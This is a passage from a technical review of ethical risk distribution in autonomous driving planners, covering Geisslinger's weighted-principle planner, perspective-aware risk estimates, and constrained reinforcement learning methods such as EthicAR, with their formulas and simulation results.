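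The collision probabilities come from a neural network that uses the map and up to two seconds of past movement to predict where each road user will go. For each tenth of a second ahead, it gives a most likely position and a bell-shaped distribution around it. The collision probability is the share of this distribution that falls within the space the car would occupy. The planner then uses each person's highest risk at any moment as their risk for the whole trajectory.

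These estimates cover uncertainty about where people will go, but not about whether the sensors have located them correctly. Geisslinger also points out that the distribution can extend beyond the road to places a vehicle cannot reach, which makes collisions on the road seem less likely than they are. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, used the same network and found that it often predicted physically impossible movements, with too much confidence about the first moments. They replaced those predictions with a simpler calculation.

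### Estimating harm

The planner estimates harm on a scale from 0 to 1. It first calculates how much the collision would change a person's speed:

Δv = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 × v_A × v_B × cos α)

A is the road user whose harm the planner is estimating, and B is the other party. Their masses are m_A and m_B, their speeds are v_A and v_B, and α is the angle between their directions of travel. The square root is their relative speed, and the fraction is the share of that speed that A absorbs.

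Suppose a car weighing 1,600 kg hits a standing pedestrian of 80 kg at 10 m/s. The pedestrian's speed changes by about 9.5 m/s (1,600 / 1,680 × 10), and the car's by about 0.5 m/s.

A second formula converts the change in speed into harm:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁ × Δv − c_area))

The constants c₀ and c₁ come from American crash records, and c_area depends on which part of a vehicle takes the impact. The constants are fitted separately for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians, cyclists and others without that protection. At the same change in speed, the unprotected person has a higher H.

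H is the probability of an injury rated 3 or higher on a standard medical scale of severity. Geisslinger and colleagues chose this definition to avoid deciding whether death is worse than a lifelong disability. But once a serious injury is nearly certain, a faster impact barely raises H, even though it makes death more likely.

The formula ignores age and sex, as German and EU rules require. It also ignores property damage, so no amount of damage can outweigh an injury. In the crash records, impacts on the driver's side appeared more harmful because the driver's seat is occupied more often than the front passenger seat. The researchers corrected for this bias by giving both sides of the vehicle the same values.

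The formula is also inaccurate for small changes in speed, because H never reaches zero, even when the speed doesn't change. Geisslinger considers this unimportant because two objects at a standstill don't collide, but it affects the pedestrian example, where the speed of the people in the car changes by only 0.5 m/s. The formula overstates their harm in the collisions where the other person is most vulnerable, which makes the risks look slightly more equal than they are.

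### A maximum acceptable risk

The maximum acceptable risk can determine whether a car overtakes. In one of Geisslinger's simulations, a car came up behind a slow scooter on a rural road with trucks coming the other way. Without a maximum, the car overtook, because the planner weighed risk against speed and the car was far below its target speed. With a maximum of one in ten million, every overtaking trajectory was too risky, so the planner kept the car behind the scooter without needing a special rule about overtaking or passing distances.

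Geisslinger and colleagues illustrate the limit with a car that stays behind cyclists for the same reason. They leave the value of the limit to public debate, and argue that societies already set such values indirectly, for example through speed limits.

The limit can only exclude dangers that appear within the two seconds the planner looks ahead. Suppose the car and an oncoming truck are 100 metres apart, both travelling at 15 m/s, when the car pulls out to pass a cyclist. They get 60 metres closer in two seconds, so the planner calculates almost no risk of a collision. But they would meet after 3.3 seconds, and the pass might take five. The car could still drop back when a later calculation detected the danger. However, unlike the Munich method of online verification, the planner doesn't check in advance that this will be possible.

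Geisslinger found that looking one second ahead was not enough to assess an overtaking manoeuvre properly. Two seconds was a compromise to limit computing time, and longer periods brought no significant improvement in preliminary tests. The truck example suggests that the right period depends on the manoeuvre.

### Four ways to count risk

For valid trajectories, the total cost includes risk, comfort and progress towards the destination. The risk part combines four ethical principles:

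Risk cost = w_B × average risk + w_E × average difference + w_M × (greatest harm)^γ − (w_B / n) × Σ rᵢRᵢ

The weights w_B, w_E and w_M determine how much each principle counts, and n is the number of road users.

The average risk is the total risk divided by n. Minimising it is a utilitarian aim, because a large risk to one person can be acceptable if it reduces the risks to others by more. The average difference compares the risks of every pair of people and penalises inequality. The greatest harm is the worst injury that anyone could suffer, however unlikely, and including it gives priority to the worst-off. The exponent γ, which is at least 1, brings the greatest harm into a range similar to that of the other terms. In the last term, Rᵢ is a person's risk and rᵢ is that person's responsibility for it, which is at least 0 and less than 1.

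The 2022 preprint misprints this formula, repeating the total-risk term with a minus sign where the responsibility term should be, which would cancel total risk. The version above follows Geisslinger's thesis and matches the preprint's own description. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) trains a driving policy using costs for total risk, equality and the worst-off.

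The table applies two of these principles to the cyclist example. The risks are illustrative and in millionths.

| Option | Passenger | Cyclist | Oncoming driver | Average risk | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squeeze past within the lane | 0 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Leave more room, closer to oncoming traffic | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2.33 | 1.33 |
| Stay behind | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Squeezing past has a lower total risk than leaving more room, but the cyclist bears all of it. If the planner gives equality the same weight as total risk, squeezing past has a penalty of 6 and leaving more room has a penalty of 3.67, so the car leaves more room. Staying behind is the safest option, although the delay could still outweigh the risk of passing. A maximum acceptable risk of two in a million would rule out both passes.

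Dividing by the number of road users keeps the costs in the same range in quiet and busy traffic. But it also means that the cyclist's risk counts for less when there are more bystanders. If seven more drivers are nearby and the pass doesn't endanger any of them, the average risk of squeezing past falls from 2 to 0.6, and the average difference falls from 4 to 1.2. The cyclist is in the same danger as before, but a shorter delay is now enough to justify the pass. The maximum acceptable risk is not an average, so it can still exclude the pass.

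### Less weight for people who cause the risk

The responsibility term reduces the weight of risks that people bring on themselves. If a pedestrian crosses on red and the developer sets her responsibility to 0.8, her risk gets a fifth of its normal weight in the average. It still counts fully towards equality and the greatest harm.

Geisslinger and colleagues give three grounds for responsibility. A person may have broken a traffic rule, which the software infers when a possible collision lies outside that person's reachable set of lawful movements. Drivers of motor vehicles always carry a little responsibility, because heavy vehicles create more danger. A road user may also be responsible because they had more opportunity to avoid the collision, like the driver behind in a rear-end crash.

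Without the division by n in this term, the planner could reduce its total cost by putting a person in more danger. Suppose there are two road users, and one has a responsibility of 0.6. That person's risk has a weight of 0.5 in the average, so subtracting 0.6 times the risk would make its weight negative. Dividing by n reduces the subtraction to 0.3 times the risk, which leaves a positive weight of 0.2.

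One argument for the term is that, without it, pedestrians might step in front of self-driving cars because they know the cars will stop. But the researchers acknowledge that the software cannot distinguish a careless pedestrian from someone running for their life. The software may also assign responsibility to a driver who swerves to avoid someone the car's sensors cannot detect. A developer would have to set the values of rᵢ without knowing how often such mistakes occur, and neither the preprint nor the thesis proposes any values.

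### When the principles conflict

Geisslinger shows how each principle, used alone, can lead to a bad choice. The table gives the three examples, with harm on the same scale from 0 to 1.

| Option A | Option B | Lower total risk | More equal | Smaller greatest harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person has a 50% chance of harm 1.0, the other has no risk | Both have a 50% chance of harm 0.6 | A | B | B |
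| Both are certain to suffer harm 1.0 | One has a 10% chance of harm 0.1, the other has no risk | B | A | B |
| One is certain to suffer harm 0.6, the other 0.5 | Both have a 50% chance of harm 1.0 | B | B | A |

In the second example, a planner that considered only equality would injure both people as badly as possible. Geisslinger concludes that a planner should combine the principles so that each makes up for the others' flaws.

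A combination can still go wrong if the weights are badly chosen. Suppose two trajectories have the same greatest harm and differ only in risk. The first gives two people risks of 0.01 and 0.03, and the second gives both people a risk of 0.03. These numbers are illustrative, not results from the planner's tests. With a weight of 1 on both total risk and equality, the costs are:

- First trajectory: 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.04
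- Second trajectory: 0.03 + 0 = 0.03

The planner chooses the second trajectory, which triples one person's risk and benefits nobody. Philosophers call this levelling down, and it is a standard objection to treating equality as valuable in itself.

With two people, raising the safer person's risk by a small amount d raises the average risk by d/2 and reduces the difference between their risks by d. Levelling down therefore improves a plan's score whenever the weight on equality is more than half the weight on total risk. The same threshold applies with more than two people if the planner raises the risk of the safest person. The 2022 test used equal weights, which are above this threshold.

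Kirchmair and Paulo criticised the planner in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (2023), which appeared in the same journal that had published the planner. According to Tolksdorf and colleagues, Kirchmair and Paulo objected that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that the principles may directly conflict in certain situations.

The worst-off principle is a plausible example of the first problem. Geisslinger and colleagues take it from the philosopher John Rawls, who wanted a society's main institutions to benefit its least advantaged members. Their planner applies it to the most severe injury in any possible collision, however improbable, so the person it treats as worst off may be at much less risk than someone else.

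Geisslinger's three examples confirm that the principles can conflict, but he treats this as a reason to combine them. Combining them is a reasonable answer to the weaknesses of each principle alone. However, the weights then determine which principle prevails in a conflict, and none of the principles determines what the weights should be.

A rulebook can rule out levelling down without using weights. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) proves, under certain assumptions about how the planner measures risk, that any trajectory with less risk than an optimal one under one rule must have more risk under some other rule that is not lower in priority. If each person's risk has its own rule and no rule concerns equality, then risks of 0.03 and 0.03 cannot be optimal when 0.01 and 0.03 are available. But if neither person has priority, the rulebook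 does not rank risks of 0.01 and 0.03 against risks of 0.02 and 0.02, so a planner needs a further fairness criterion to choose between them.

### Results in 2,000 simulated scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues compared their ethical planner with a selfish one, which considers only the risk to the car, and a standard one, which doesn't consider risk. They ran all three in 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of simulated traffic scenes. Some scenarios came from recordings of real traffic in different countries, and others were designed to be dangerous.

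The other road users followed fixed paths and did not react to the car, so only the car could avoid a collision. The researchers therefore switched off the responsibility term and gave the other three principles equal weights.

Most of the calculated risks were close to zero, so the researchers compared the 100 highest for each planner. The standard planner produced the highest risks for everyone. The ethical and selfish planners put the car at similar risk, but the ethical planner put others at much less risk, especially pedestrians and cyclists. The harm from simulated crashes was weaker evidence for the ethical planner, because total harm to other road users was similar with the ethical and selfish planners. The researchers attribute this partly to the small number of crashes and partly to inaccuracies in the risk model.

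In the thesis, Geisslinger repeated the test with weights from an online survey. Participants saw nine pairs of options like those in the table of conflicts and chose the fairer distribution in each, without knowing which person they might be. The 247 participants' weights averaged 0.53 for total risk, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for the worst-off. Equality has less than half the weight of total risk, which avoids the levelling down described above. Most participants were young men, and Germans were heavily overrepresented, so the survey is better evidence that the method works than of what the public wants.

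The next table shows the total harm from all crashes. Each total is the sum of the values of H, so 15 corresponds to about 15 expected serious injuries. The figures for others also include vulnerable road users.

| Planner | Car | Others | Vulnerable road users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Ethical, with survey weights | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
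| Total risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst-off only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |

The ethical planner caused less than half as much harm to vulnerable road users as the selfish one, but about 6% more harm to the car's occupants. Total harm was only 2% lower, so the planners differed mainly in how they distributed harm.

Most of this protection seems to come from counting everyone's risk, not from the extra fairness principles. The planner that minimised only total risk protected vulnerable road users almost as well and everyone else slightly better. Adding equality and priority for the worst-off reduced harm to vulnerable road users by 0.08 but increased total harm by 0.31. With so few crashes, differences of this size could be due to chance.

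Used alone, the worst-off principle led to nearly as much total harm as the standard planner. Because the principle ignores probability, a planner following it can choose a likely crash over a very unlikely one that would be slightly worse. Equality alone gave vulnerable road users the most protection, but total harm was about a third higher than with the ethical planner.

Geisslinger found that the ethical and selfish planners usually chose very similar trajectories, so someone watching the car would rarely notice which one it was using. The differences in harm appeared only over many scenarios. But in some scenarios, the trajectories chosen under different principles were on average more than 10 metres apart after two seconds. He suggests collecting scenarios where the principles conflict and using them to test cars from any manufacturer, without access to the software. Regulators would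 still have to decide which behaviour passes.

### Risk as other people see it

People around a self-driving car don't know what it is about to do. For example, the car may overtake through another driver's blind spot and cut in safely by its own calculations, but still surprise that driver. Tolksdorf and colleagues argue that a fair planner should also estimate the risk from the other driver's perspective, including that driver's uncertainty about the car. The same reasoning applies to a cyclist who hasn't heard the car behind and may move out to avoid a pothole.

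Critics say that Geisslinger's planner uses only the car's perspective. They are right about uncertainty, but wrong that the planner ignores differences in how badly a collision would hurt each side. The harm formula includes these differences, as the values of 9.5 m/s for the pedestrian and 0.5 m/s for the car show.

Tolksdorf and colleagues compared three planners in 683 CommonRoad scenarios, of which 547 were at T-junctions, 71 involved merging and 65 came from recorded traffic on an American motorway. The egoistic planner minimised the risk from the car's perspective, the altruistic one minimised it from everyone else's, and the collective one minimised the average of the two. All three also tried to keep the car close to its intended path and speed.

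The collective planner reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3% compared with the egoistic planner, depending on how uncertain others were about the car. It increased the risk to the car by 7.5 to 8.7%. The altruistic planner performed worst overall because it put the car at much more risk without consistently making others much safer than the collective planner did.

At one T-junction, the egoistic car turned left ahead of an approaching vehicle, while the other two stopped to let that vehicle pass. Considering others did not always slow the car. In a merging scenario, the collective car accelerated into a narrow gap when the other drivers could predict its movements well. When they were less certain, it slowed and merged into a larger gap behind them.

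These percentages are changes in calculated risk, not in crashes. Some improvement was likely because the collective planner minimises the same kind of number that the researchers used to compare the planners. The other vehicles didn't react to the car, and the researchers set these vehicles' uncertainty by hand at three levels because methods for estimating it are still at an early stage. In the model, a small increase in the car's own risk can greatly reduce the risk to others. To use the method on the road, a developer would need a reliable estimate of what each cyclist and driver expects the car to do.

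### When no trajectory meets the limit

The planner rejects trajectories that exceed the maximum acceptable risk only if it has found one that meets the limit. If none does, it ignores comfort and progress and chooses the remaining trajectory with the lowest risk cost. The limit is therefore a soft constraint that does not hold in the most dangerous situations.

Geisslinger tested how often this happens by adding the limit to the standard planner. With the limit set at one in 100,000, the calculated risk still exceeded it in about 3% of planning steps. This figure would probably be lower in ordinary traffic, because many of the scenarios were deliberately difficult.

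With the ethical planner, total harm fell from 15.21 without a limit to 12.00 with a limit of one in 100,000, but rose to 12.73 with a stricter limit of one in a million. Geisslinger suggests that this increase may occur because the simulated vehicles never react, so they can hit a car that slows down or stops. He also found that how harm was shared between the car and others depended mainly on the weights and little on the limit.

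As with a rulebook, the planner's guarantee covers only the trajectories it generated. Among those in the highest available level, the car follows the one with the lowest modelled cost, but the risk to a cyclist can still exceed the limit. Generating more trajectories would give the planner more to choose from, but each one takes time. Geisslinger's prototype needed about 2.7 milliseconds per trajectory on one core of a laptop processor, plus about 107 milliseconds to predict the movements of five road users. With 100 trajectories, each calculation would take almost 0.4 seconds, but the planner is supposed to finish one every tenth of a second. He expected faster code and parallel computing to solve this, but had not yet tested the planner in a real car.

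## How can a trained driving policy be held to an ethical limit?

Geisslinger's planner estimates the risk of every candidate trajectory while the car is moving, and his prototype did this too slowly. Reinforcement learning moves most of this computation to training. A neural network, the policy, drives in a simulator, and training gradually makes the actions that earned more reward more likely. On the road, the network turns what the car observes directly into an action without calculating the risk of each option, so an ethical limit has to take effect during training.

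### Penalties and limits

The simplest method is to take away reward when something bad happens. In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) give their simulated car 25 points for arriving, plus points for speed and progress. It loses 10 points for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist or for leaving the road.

Suppose squeezing past a cyclist earns one extra point. A collision carries a 15-point penalty and ends the drive, so the car also misses out on the extra point and the 25 points for arriving. Squeezing past then raises the expected reward whenever the chance of a collision is below 1 in 41, or about 2.4%. Raising the collision penalty to 1,500 points would lower this threshold to about 0.07%. The developer has to guess a penalty, train the network, see how it drives and try again. The experts in Svegliato and colleagues' test found this kind of adjustment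 slow and often got it wrong.

Constrained reinforcement learning keeps harm out of the reward and counts it as a separate cost with its own limit:

maximise J(π) subject to D(π) ≤ η

Here π is the policy, J(π) is the expected total reward on a drive, D(π) is the expected total cost, and η is the limit. Both totals usually weight later steps slightly less.

The developer no longer has to decide how much added danger a gain in speed is worth, but must still decide how much danger is acceptable. Li, Yuan and colleagues base the limit for a car merging into traffic on the passenger's risk preference. This has the same problem as the ethical knob, because the passenger would decide how much risk other drivers must accept.

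### A price that rises during training

Most training methods cannot handle the limit directly, so they turn it into a penalty whose size changes. The policy is trained to maximise

J(π) − λ × (D(π) − η)

where λ, called the multiplier, is never negative. After each round of training, the software raises λ if the average cost was above the limit and lowers it if the cost was below. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned price of breaking the constraint.

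Suppose the policy can either squeeze past cyclists, for a reward of 10 and a cost of 1.6 per trip, or wait, for a reward of 8 and a cost of 0.1. The cost limit is 0.6. The table shows each option's reward minus λ times its cost.

| Multiplier λ | Squeeze past | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 |
| 1 | 8.4 | 7.9 |
| 2 | 6.8 | 7.8 |

Waiting becomes the better choice once λ exceeds 1.33. Suppose λ starts at 0 and changes each round by half the difference between the cost and the limit. After three rounds it reaches 1.5, and the policy switches to waiting. The cost is now below the limit, so λ falls to 1.25 and squeezing past becomes the better choice again. From then on, the policy squeezes past in one round out of three. The average cost over these rounds is exactly 0.6, but the developer keeps only the policy from the last round, whose cost is either 1.6 or 0.1.

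Real networks change more gradually, but they oscillate for the same reason. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this instability a widely recognised problem. One remedy, from Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, also makes the multiplier respond to the current size of the violation and to how quickly it is changing. The 2026 paper's method adds an immediate penalty for violations and learns a different multiplier for each situation, so that danger could be penalised more heavily behind a cyclist than on an empty road.

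Unlike a hard constraint, the limit does not rule out any action. In the example, the best policy under the limit would squeeze past on a third of trips, chosen at random, because this earns the most reward at an average cost of 0.6.

If the policy still exceeds the limit, the multiplier keeps rising. This helps only if the network can find a way to drive that incurs less penalty. If it can't, training ends with the limit broken, or the penalty becomes so large that the safest option is to barely drive at all. The multiplier is used only during training, so nothing in the policy stops the car when it exceeds the limit on the road.

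In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) used a standard multiplier method to train ten policies with a cost limit of 25 in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, in dense traffic on large maps. In tests after training, all ten policies exceeded the limit, and the average cost was 149.8. When they added a reward based on how a model that compares images with text rated the scene, the average cost fell to 105.1, but part of the improvement may have come from driving less. With the added reward, 28.6% of trips had no cost and very little reward, compared with 5.2% without it.

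### How EthicAR is built

Li and Okhrin apply the multiplier method to ethical risk in a system called EthicAR. They revised their paper in November 2025 and renamed it *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving*. The new abstract refers to "ethics-aware cost signals", which describes the system more accurately than "moral reasoning", the phrase in the original subtitle. The abstract also reports 25 to 45% fewer conflicts than comparison methods at matched task success, across two benchmarks and five training runs, with comfort measures within 5%. The detailed results below come from the version with the original title.

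EthicAR has a trained decision level and a conventional execution level. At the decision level, a network receives the car's speed and position, two points on the route ahead, and the relative positions and speeds of up to eight vehicles and four pedestrians or cyclists. It also has a memory of recent moments, which helps it estimate how people are moving. It outputs a target lateral position on the road, a target speed, and the time in which to reach them, up to two seconds.

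The execution level fits a smooth curve from the car's current state to this target. One standard controller then adjusts the speed, and another steers along the curve. This keeps the ride comfortable, and the network doesn't have to learn to operate the steering and pedals. The curve depends only on the car's current state and the target, so the ethical choice is made entirely at the decision level.

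The cost uses the same harm formula as Geisslinger's planner and gives equal weight to average risk, inequality and the greatest possible harm. A selfish version counts only the average risk to the car. Neither cost gives extra weight to cyclists or pedestrians, although the reward penalises hitting them more than hitting a vehicle.

EthicAR estimates the probability of a collision in two steps. It first checks whether rectangles around the car and the other road user would overlap on their expected paths. If they would not, the probability is zero. If they would, it calculates

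P = e^(−k²/2)

where k is the distance between the car's planned position and the other's predicted position, measured in standard deviations of the prediction. P is 61% at one standard deviation and 14% at two.

This is fast, but it has a serious weakness in the cyclist example. If the predicted gap between the car and the cyclist is 20 centimetres, the pass adds nothing to the average risk or the inequality, even though the cyclist might swerve. P also measures closeness more than the chance of contact, so a risk of 0.07 does not mean a 7% chance of serious injury. The numbers are useful mainly for comparing policies, and a regulator could not use them to work out how many injuries a limit of 0.6 allows.

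### Learning from rare danger

Measured danger is close to zero at most moments, with occasional peaks. A network trained on randomly chosen moments therefore gets few examples of danger, and even fewer as its driving improves. *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives this as the main reason constrained methods often fail to eliminate violations completely.

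EthicAR stores its experiences and replays the most informative ones more often. It predicts the future reward and cost from each moment and measures how wrong each prediction was. The priority of a moment is

priority = w_r × reward error + w_c × cost error

The weights add up to 1, and the larger error gets the larger weight, up to five sixths. For example, a near miss with a reward error of 1 and a cost error of 4 has weights of 0.2 and 0.8, so its priority is 3.4. An ordinary moment with errors of 1 and 0.1 has a priority of 0.85.

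Replaying near misses so often could train the policy as if they were more common than they are. The method therefore reduces the effect of each replayed moment in proportion to how much more often it was chosen. This correction is partial at first and complete by the end of training.

Replay can only repeat dangerous situations that the simulator has already produced, so it can't show the policy a cyclist swerving around a pothole if that never happened in the training data. Fan, Zhang and colleagues, in *Safety-Polarized and Prioritized Reinforcement Learning*, also use prioritised replay, but choose which moments to replay based on the error in predicting whether an action can lead to an unsafe state. They report nearly the maximum possible safety on several driving and control tasks.

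### Results on 75 unseen scenarios

Li and Okhrin trained each version for 1.5 million steps on 1,300 scenarios that Waymo had recorded in six American cities, using cost limits of 0.6, 0.75 and 1.0. In their reported training results with a limit of 1.0, only the full EthicAR system kept the ethical cost within the limit. Versions without prioritised replay or without memory earned similar rewards but did not consistently stay below it.

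They then tested the policies on 75 unseen scenarios from the same dataset. The table shows the average risks at a limit of 0.6, with the spread after the ± sign. It also includes the two versions without a cost limit for comparison.

| Version | Risk to others | Risk to the car |
|---|---|---|
| EthicAR, ethical cost | 0.071 ± 0.074 | 0.029 ± 0.016 |
| EthicAR, selfish cost | 0.099 ± 0.070 | 0.041 ± 0.014 |
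| Ethical cost as a penalty in the reward, no limit | 0.158 ± 0.135 | 0.045 ± 0.015 |
| Ethical cost, without prioritised replay | 0.165 ± 0.135 | 0.049 ± 0.020 |
| Ethical cost, without memory | 0.213 ± 0.193 | 0.046 ± 0.023 |
| No risk cost and no limit | 0.398 ± 0.177 | 0.082 ± 0.054 |

The full system put others at less than half the risk that the penalty version did, but the separate limit alone does not explain the difference. Without prioritised replay, the constrained version did no better than the penalty version, and without memory it did worse. The constraint seems to work only if the network is trained on enough dangerous situations and retains information about how people were moving.

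The comparison with the selfish version is less clear. The average risks differ by 0.028, but the spreads are more than twice that difference, so the selfish version probably did better in many scenarios. Li and Okhrin also applied the same numerical limits to two costs with different formulas, so a limit of 0.6 may have been easier for the selfish version to meet. Constrained training generally does little to reduce a cost once it is below the limit.

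This might also explain why the ethical version was safer for the car itself, which is surprising because Geisslinger's ethical planner put the occupants at slightly more risk than his selfish one. Li and Okhrin attribute their result to interaction in traffic, where driving considerately also protects the car. This is plausible, but with a limit of 1.0 the selfish version was slightly safer for the car, at 0.025 compared with 0.031.

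Tightening the limit from 1.0 to 0.75 and then 0.6 reduced the risk to others in the ethical version, as intended, from 0.099 to 0.088 and then 0.071. In the selfish version, that risk rose from 0.119 to 0.157 before falling to 0.099, which is less surprising because the selfish version's limit did not apply to the risk to others.

### Behind the cyclist

In one test scenario, which closely matches the cyclist example, the car is behind a cyclist on a two-way road with dense oncoming traffic. The policy with no risk cost starts 3.2 seconds from hitting the cyclist. It steers to one side until it is no longer on a collision course, then immediately tries to overtake through an uncomfortably small gap. The versions without prioritised replay or memory also make risky attempts to overtake.

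The full EthicAR system stays behind the cyclist and keeps its maximum risk to others at about 0.1. It waits because it learned in training that such passes are usually penalized. No rule forbids it to overtake, and it doesn't calculate any risk at that moment. An investigator asking why the car waited would therefore find no rejected trajectory in the log, whereas the log from Geisslinger's planner would contain one.

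EthicAR also gave way to a vehicle that turned right into its path, even though EthicAR had priority. In the same scenario, the policy with no risk cost and the version without prioritised replay both crashed. Li and Okhrin selected these scenarios to illustrate ethical conflicts, so they show what the policy can do but not how often it does it.

The tests are also easier than real traffic in some ways. The network receives accurate positions and speeds for everyone it tracks. To calculate the cost during training, EthicAR predicts the movements of other vehicles but uses the recorded paths that pedestrians and cyclists actually took, with some random noise added. As in Geisslinger's tests, the cyclists don't react to the car. Li and Okhrin plan to add predictions for pedestrians and cyclists.

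### A safe average and a dangerous trip

Because the limit applies to an average, a policy with a cost of 0 on 99 trips and 60 on one still meets EthicAR's strictest limit of 0.6. A test of 75 trips would have a 47% chance of missing an event that happens once in a hundred trips. A test would need about 300 trips to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

The dangerous trips may also be concentrated in one group, such as trips involving cyclists. If only one trip in a hundred involves a cyclist, a policy that drives perfectly among cars and terribly around cyclists could meet the limit while cyclists bear all of the risk. EthicAR's inequality term compares people who are near the car at the same time, so it does not detect when one group is at more risk over many trips. A developer could add a separate limit for cyclists, averaged only over trips where a cyclist is present.

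A driving policy can meet a cost limit on average and still exceed it on individual trips. One of Tetteh and Fleming's policies in medium traffic had an average cost of 17.0, below the limit of 25, but its cost was more than 100 on 3 of its 50 test trips.

In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026), Tetteh and Fleming measured the problem more systematically with simulated robots that had to reach a goal without entering hazardous areas. They tested five standard methods and compared the average safety penalty on the worst 10% of trips with the same limit of 25. One method, Constrained Policy Optimization, restricts each training update to keep the estimated penalty near the limit. Its penalty averaged 19 over all trips but 139 over the worst 10%. Across all the methods and tasks, the average for the worst 10% was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit.

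### Limits on the worst trips

A stricter method limits the average cost of the worst trips, known as the conditional value at risk (CVaR). In the example where one trip has a cost of 60, the average is 12 for the worst 5% of trips and 60 for the worst 1%. The policy would fail a limit of 0.6 on either average.

*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) explains that a CVaR constraint keeps the expected loss in the worst share of cases below a chosen threshold. So if the worst 5% of trips have an average loss of no more than 0.6, at most 5% of trips can have a loss above 0.6. This is much stronger than a limit on the overall average, but it still allows very rare disasters. Among 10,000 trips, the worst 5% are 500 trips, and one of them could have a loss of 300 if the other 499 had none.

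Developers can also limit the probability that a trip's cost exceeds a threshold. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) takes this approach and is named after an inequality that bounds this probability using only the average and the standard deviation:

P(cost ≥ average + t) ≤ s² / (s² + t²)

Here s is the standard deviation and t is the distance from the average to the threshold. If trips have an average cost of 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.5, then at most 8% of them can have a cost of 2 or more, whatever the shape of the distribution. The paper also proves worst-case bounds on how far the policy can violate its constraint during training. But a cost of 3 counts the same as a cost of 300 under a limit on probability, because both are over the threshold.

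These guarantees concern the true distribution of costs, but training has to estimate that distribution from a limited number of trips, and the worst trips are the rarest in that sample. Collecting the same number of relevant trips takes about ten times as much driving for a limit on the worst 1% as for a limit on the worst 10%.

Theory also doesn't ensure that training will find a policy that meets the limit and still drives usefully. Tetteh and Fleming tried four stricter approaches on the robot tasks:

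- Maximise reward only where the network predicts that the robot can stay safe, and otherwise minimise danger.
- Tell the network how much of its cost allowance remains on the current trip, and penalise it once the allowance has run out.
- Raise the multiplier according to the costliest recent trips.
- Predict the full range of future costs for each action and penalise the worst part.

None of them brought the worst 10% of trips within the limit when hazards were dense. As the constraints became stricter, the robots almost stopped making progress, yet the worst trips remained more than five times over the limit. More frequent replay of the moments that counted toward the limit did not solve the problem either.

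The results were much better for simulated running robots that had to keep below a speed limit. On the two tasks where the worst trips had originally been least safe, several methods met the tail limit while still earning a high reward, including an ordinary multiplier with a stricter limit on the average. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that tail limits work when the policy can often be safe and successful on the same trip. A speed limit allows this, but hazards may lie where the robot has to go. A car passing cyclists on a narrow, busy road is probably more like the robot among hazards.

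The software can enforce a per-trip limit if it tracks the cost as the car drives. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) divides the remaining allowance by the number of steps left. With 0.6 left and 60 steps to go, the next action may have a cost of at most 0.01. If every action stays within its share, the total cannot exceed the allowance on any trip. This requires an accurate estimate of each action's cost, at least one available action within the share, and a mechanism that replaces unsafe actions while the car is driving.

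### Outside the training conditions

Constrained training limits the cost in simulated traffic, so a policy may exceed the limit in traffic that differs from the simulation. Tetteh and Fleming could not test this in their driving experiments, because the simulator drew the test scenarios from the same pool as the training scenarios.

In *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025) tested five constrained methods on recorded traffic from two large driving datasets, Waymo and nuPlan. They trained on 5,000 scenarios from each and tested on 1,000 others. Each step in which the car was in a collision or off the road had a cost of 2.

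On the Waymo data, the policies' average costs ranged from 1.15 to 2.61 per scenario, compared with 0.16 for the recorded human driving. The policy with the lowest cost reached its destination in only 67% of scenarios, while the others did so in 81 to 89%. The costs also varied greatly. One method averaged 2.00 with a standard deviation of 6.38, which suggests that a few very bad scenarios produced much of the cost.

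Keswani and Bhattacharyya then gave each policy a second network that predicts how many steps remain before the next violation. This reduced costs for four of the five methods on the Waymo data but only three on nuPlan, where the cost in one case more than doubled, from 2.49 to 5.17. The predictions generally made the policies more robust to added noise in the simulated lidar.

Without further training, policies trained on Waymo's more varied traffic did better on nuPlan than policies trained on nuPlan did on Waymo, so variety in training matters as well as the number of scenarios. However, both datasets record real roads, and neither shows how a policy would handle different conditions, such as a city with far more cyclists.

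In a comparable case from medicine, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) tested eight constrained reinforcement learning methods on simulated diabetes management (*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*). Policies that met their safety limits during training often broke them with patients they had not been trained on.

Tomashevskiy tried to solve this problem by adjusting the constraints as driving conditions changed. A simulated car had to merge onto a motorway while traffic density, other drivers' aggressiveness and the quality of the car's sensors varied. The software estimated current conditions, predicted upcoming ones, and required larger gaps when it predicted more danger. It also became more cautious when conditions were changing faster than the policy seemed able to adapt.

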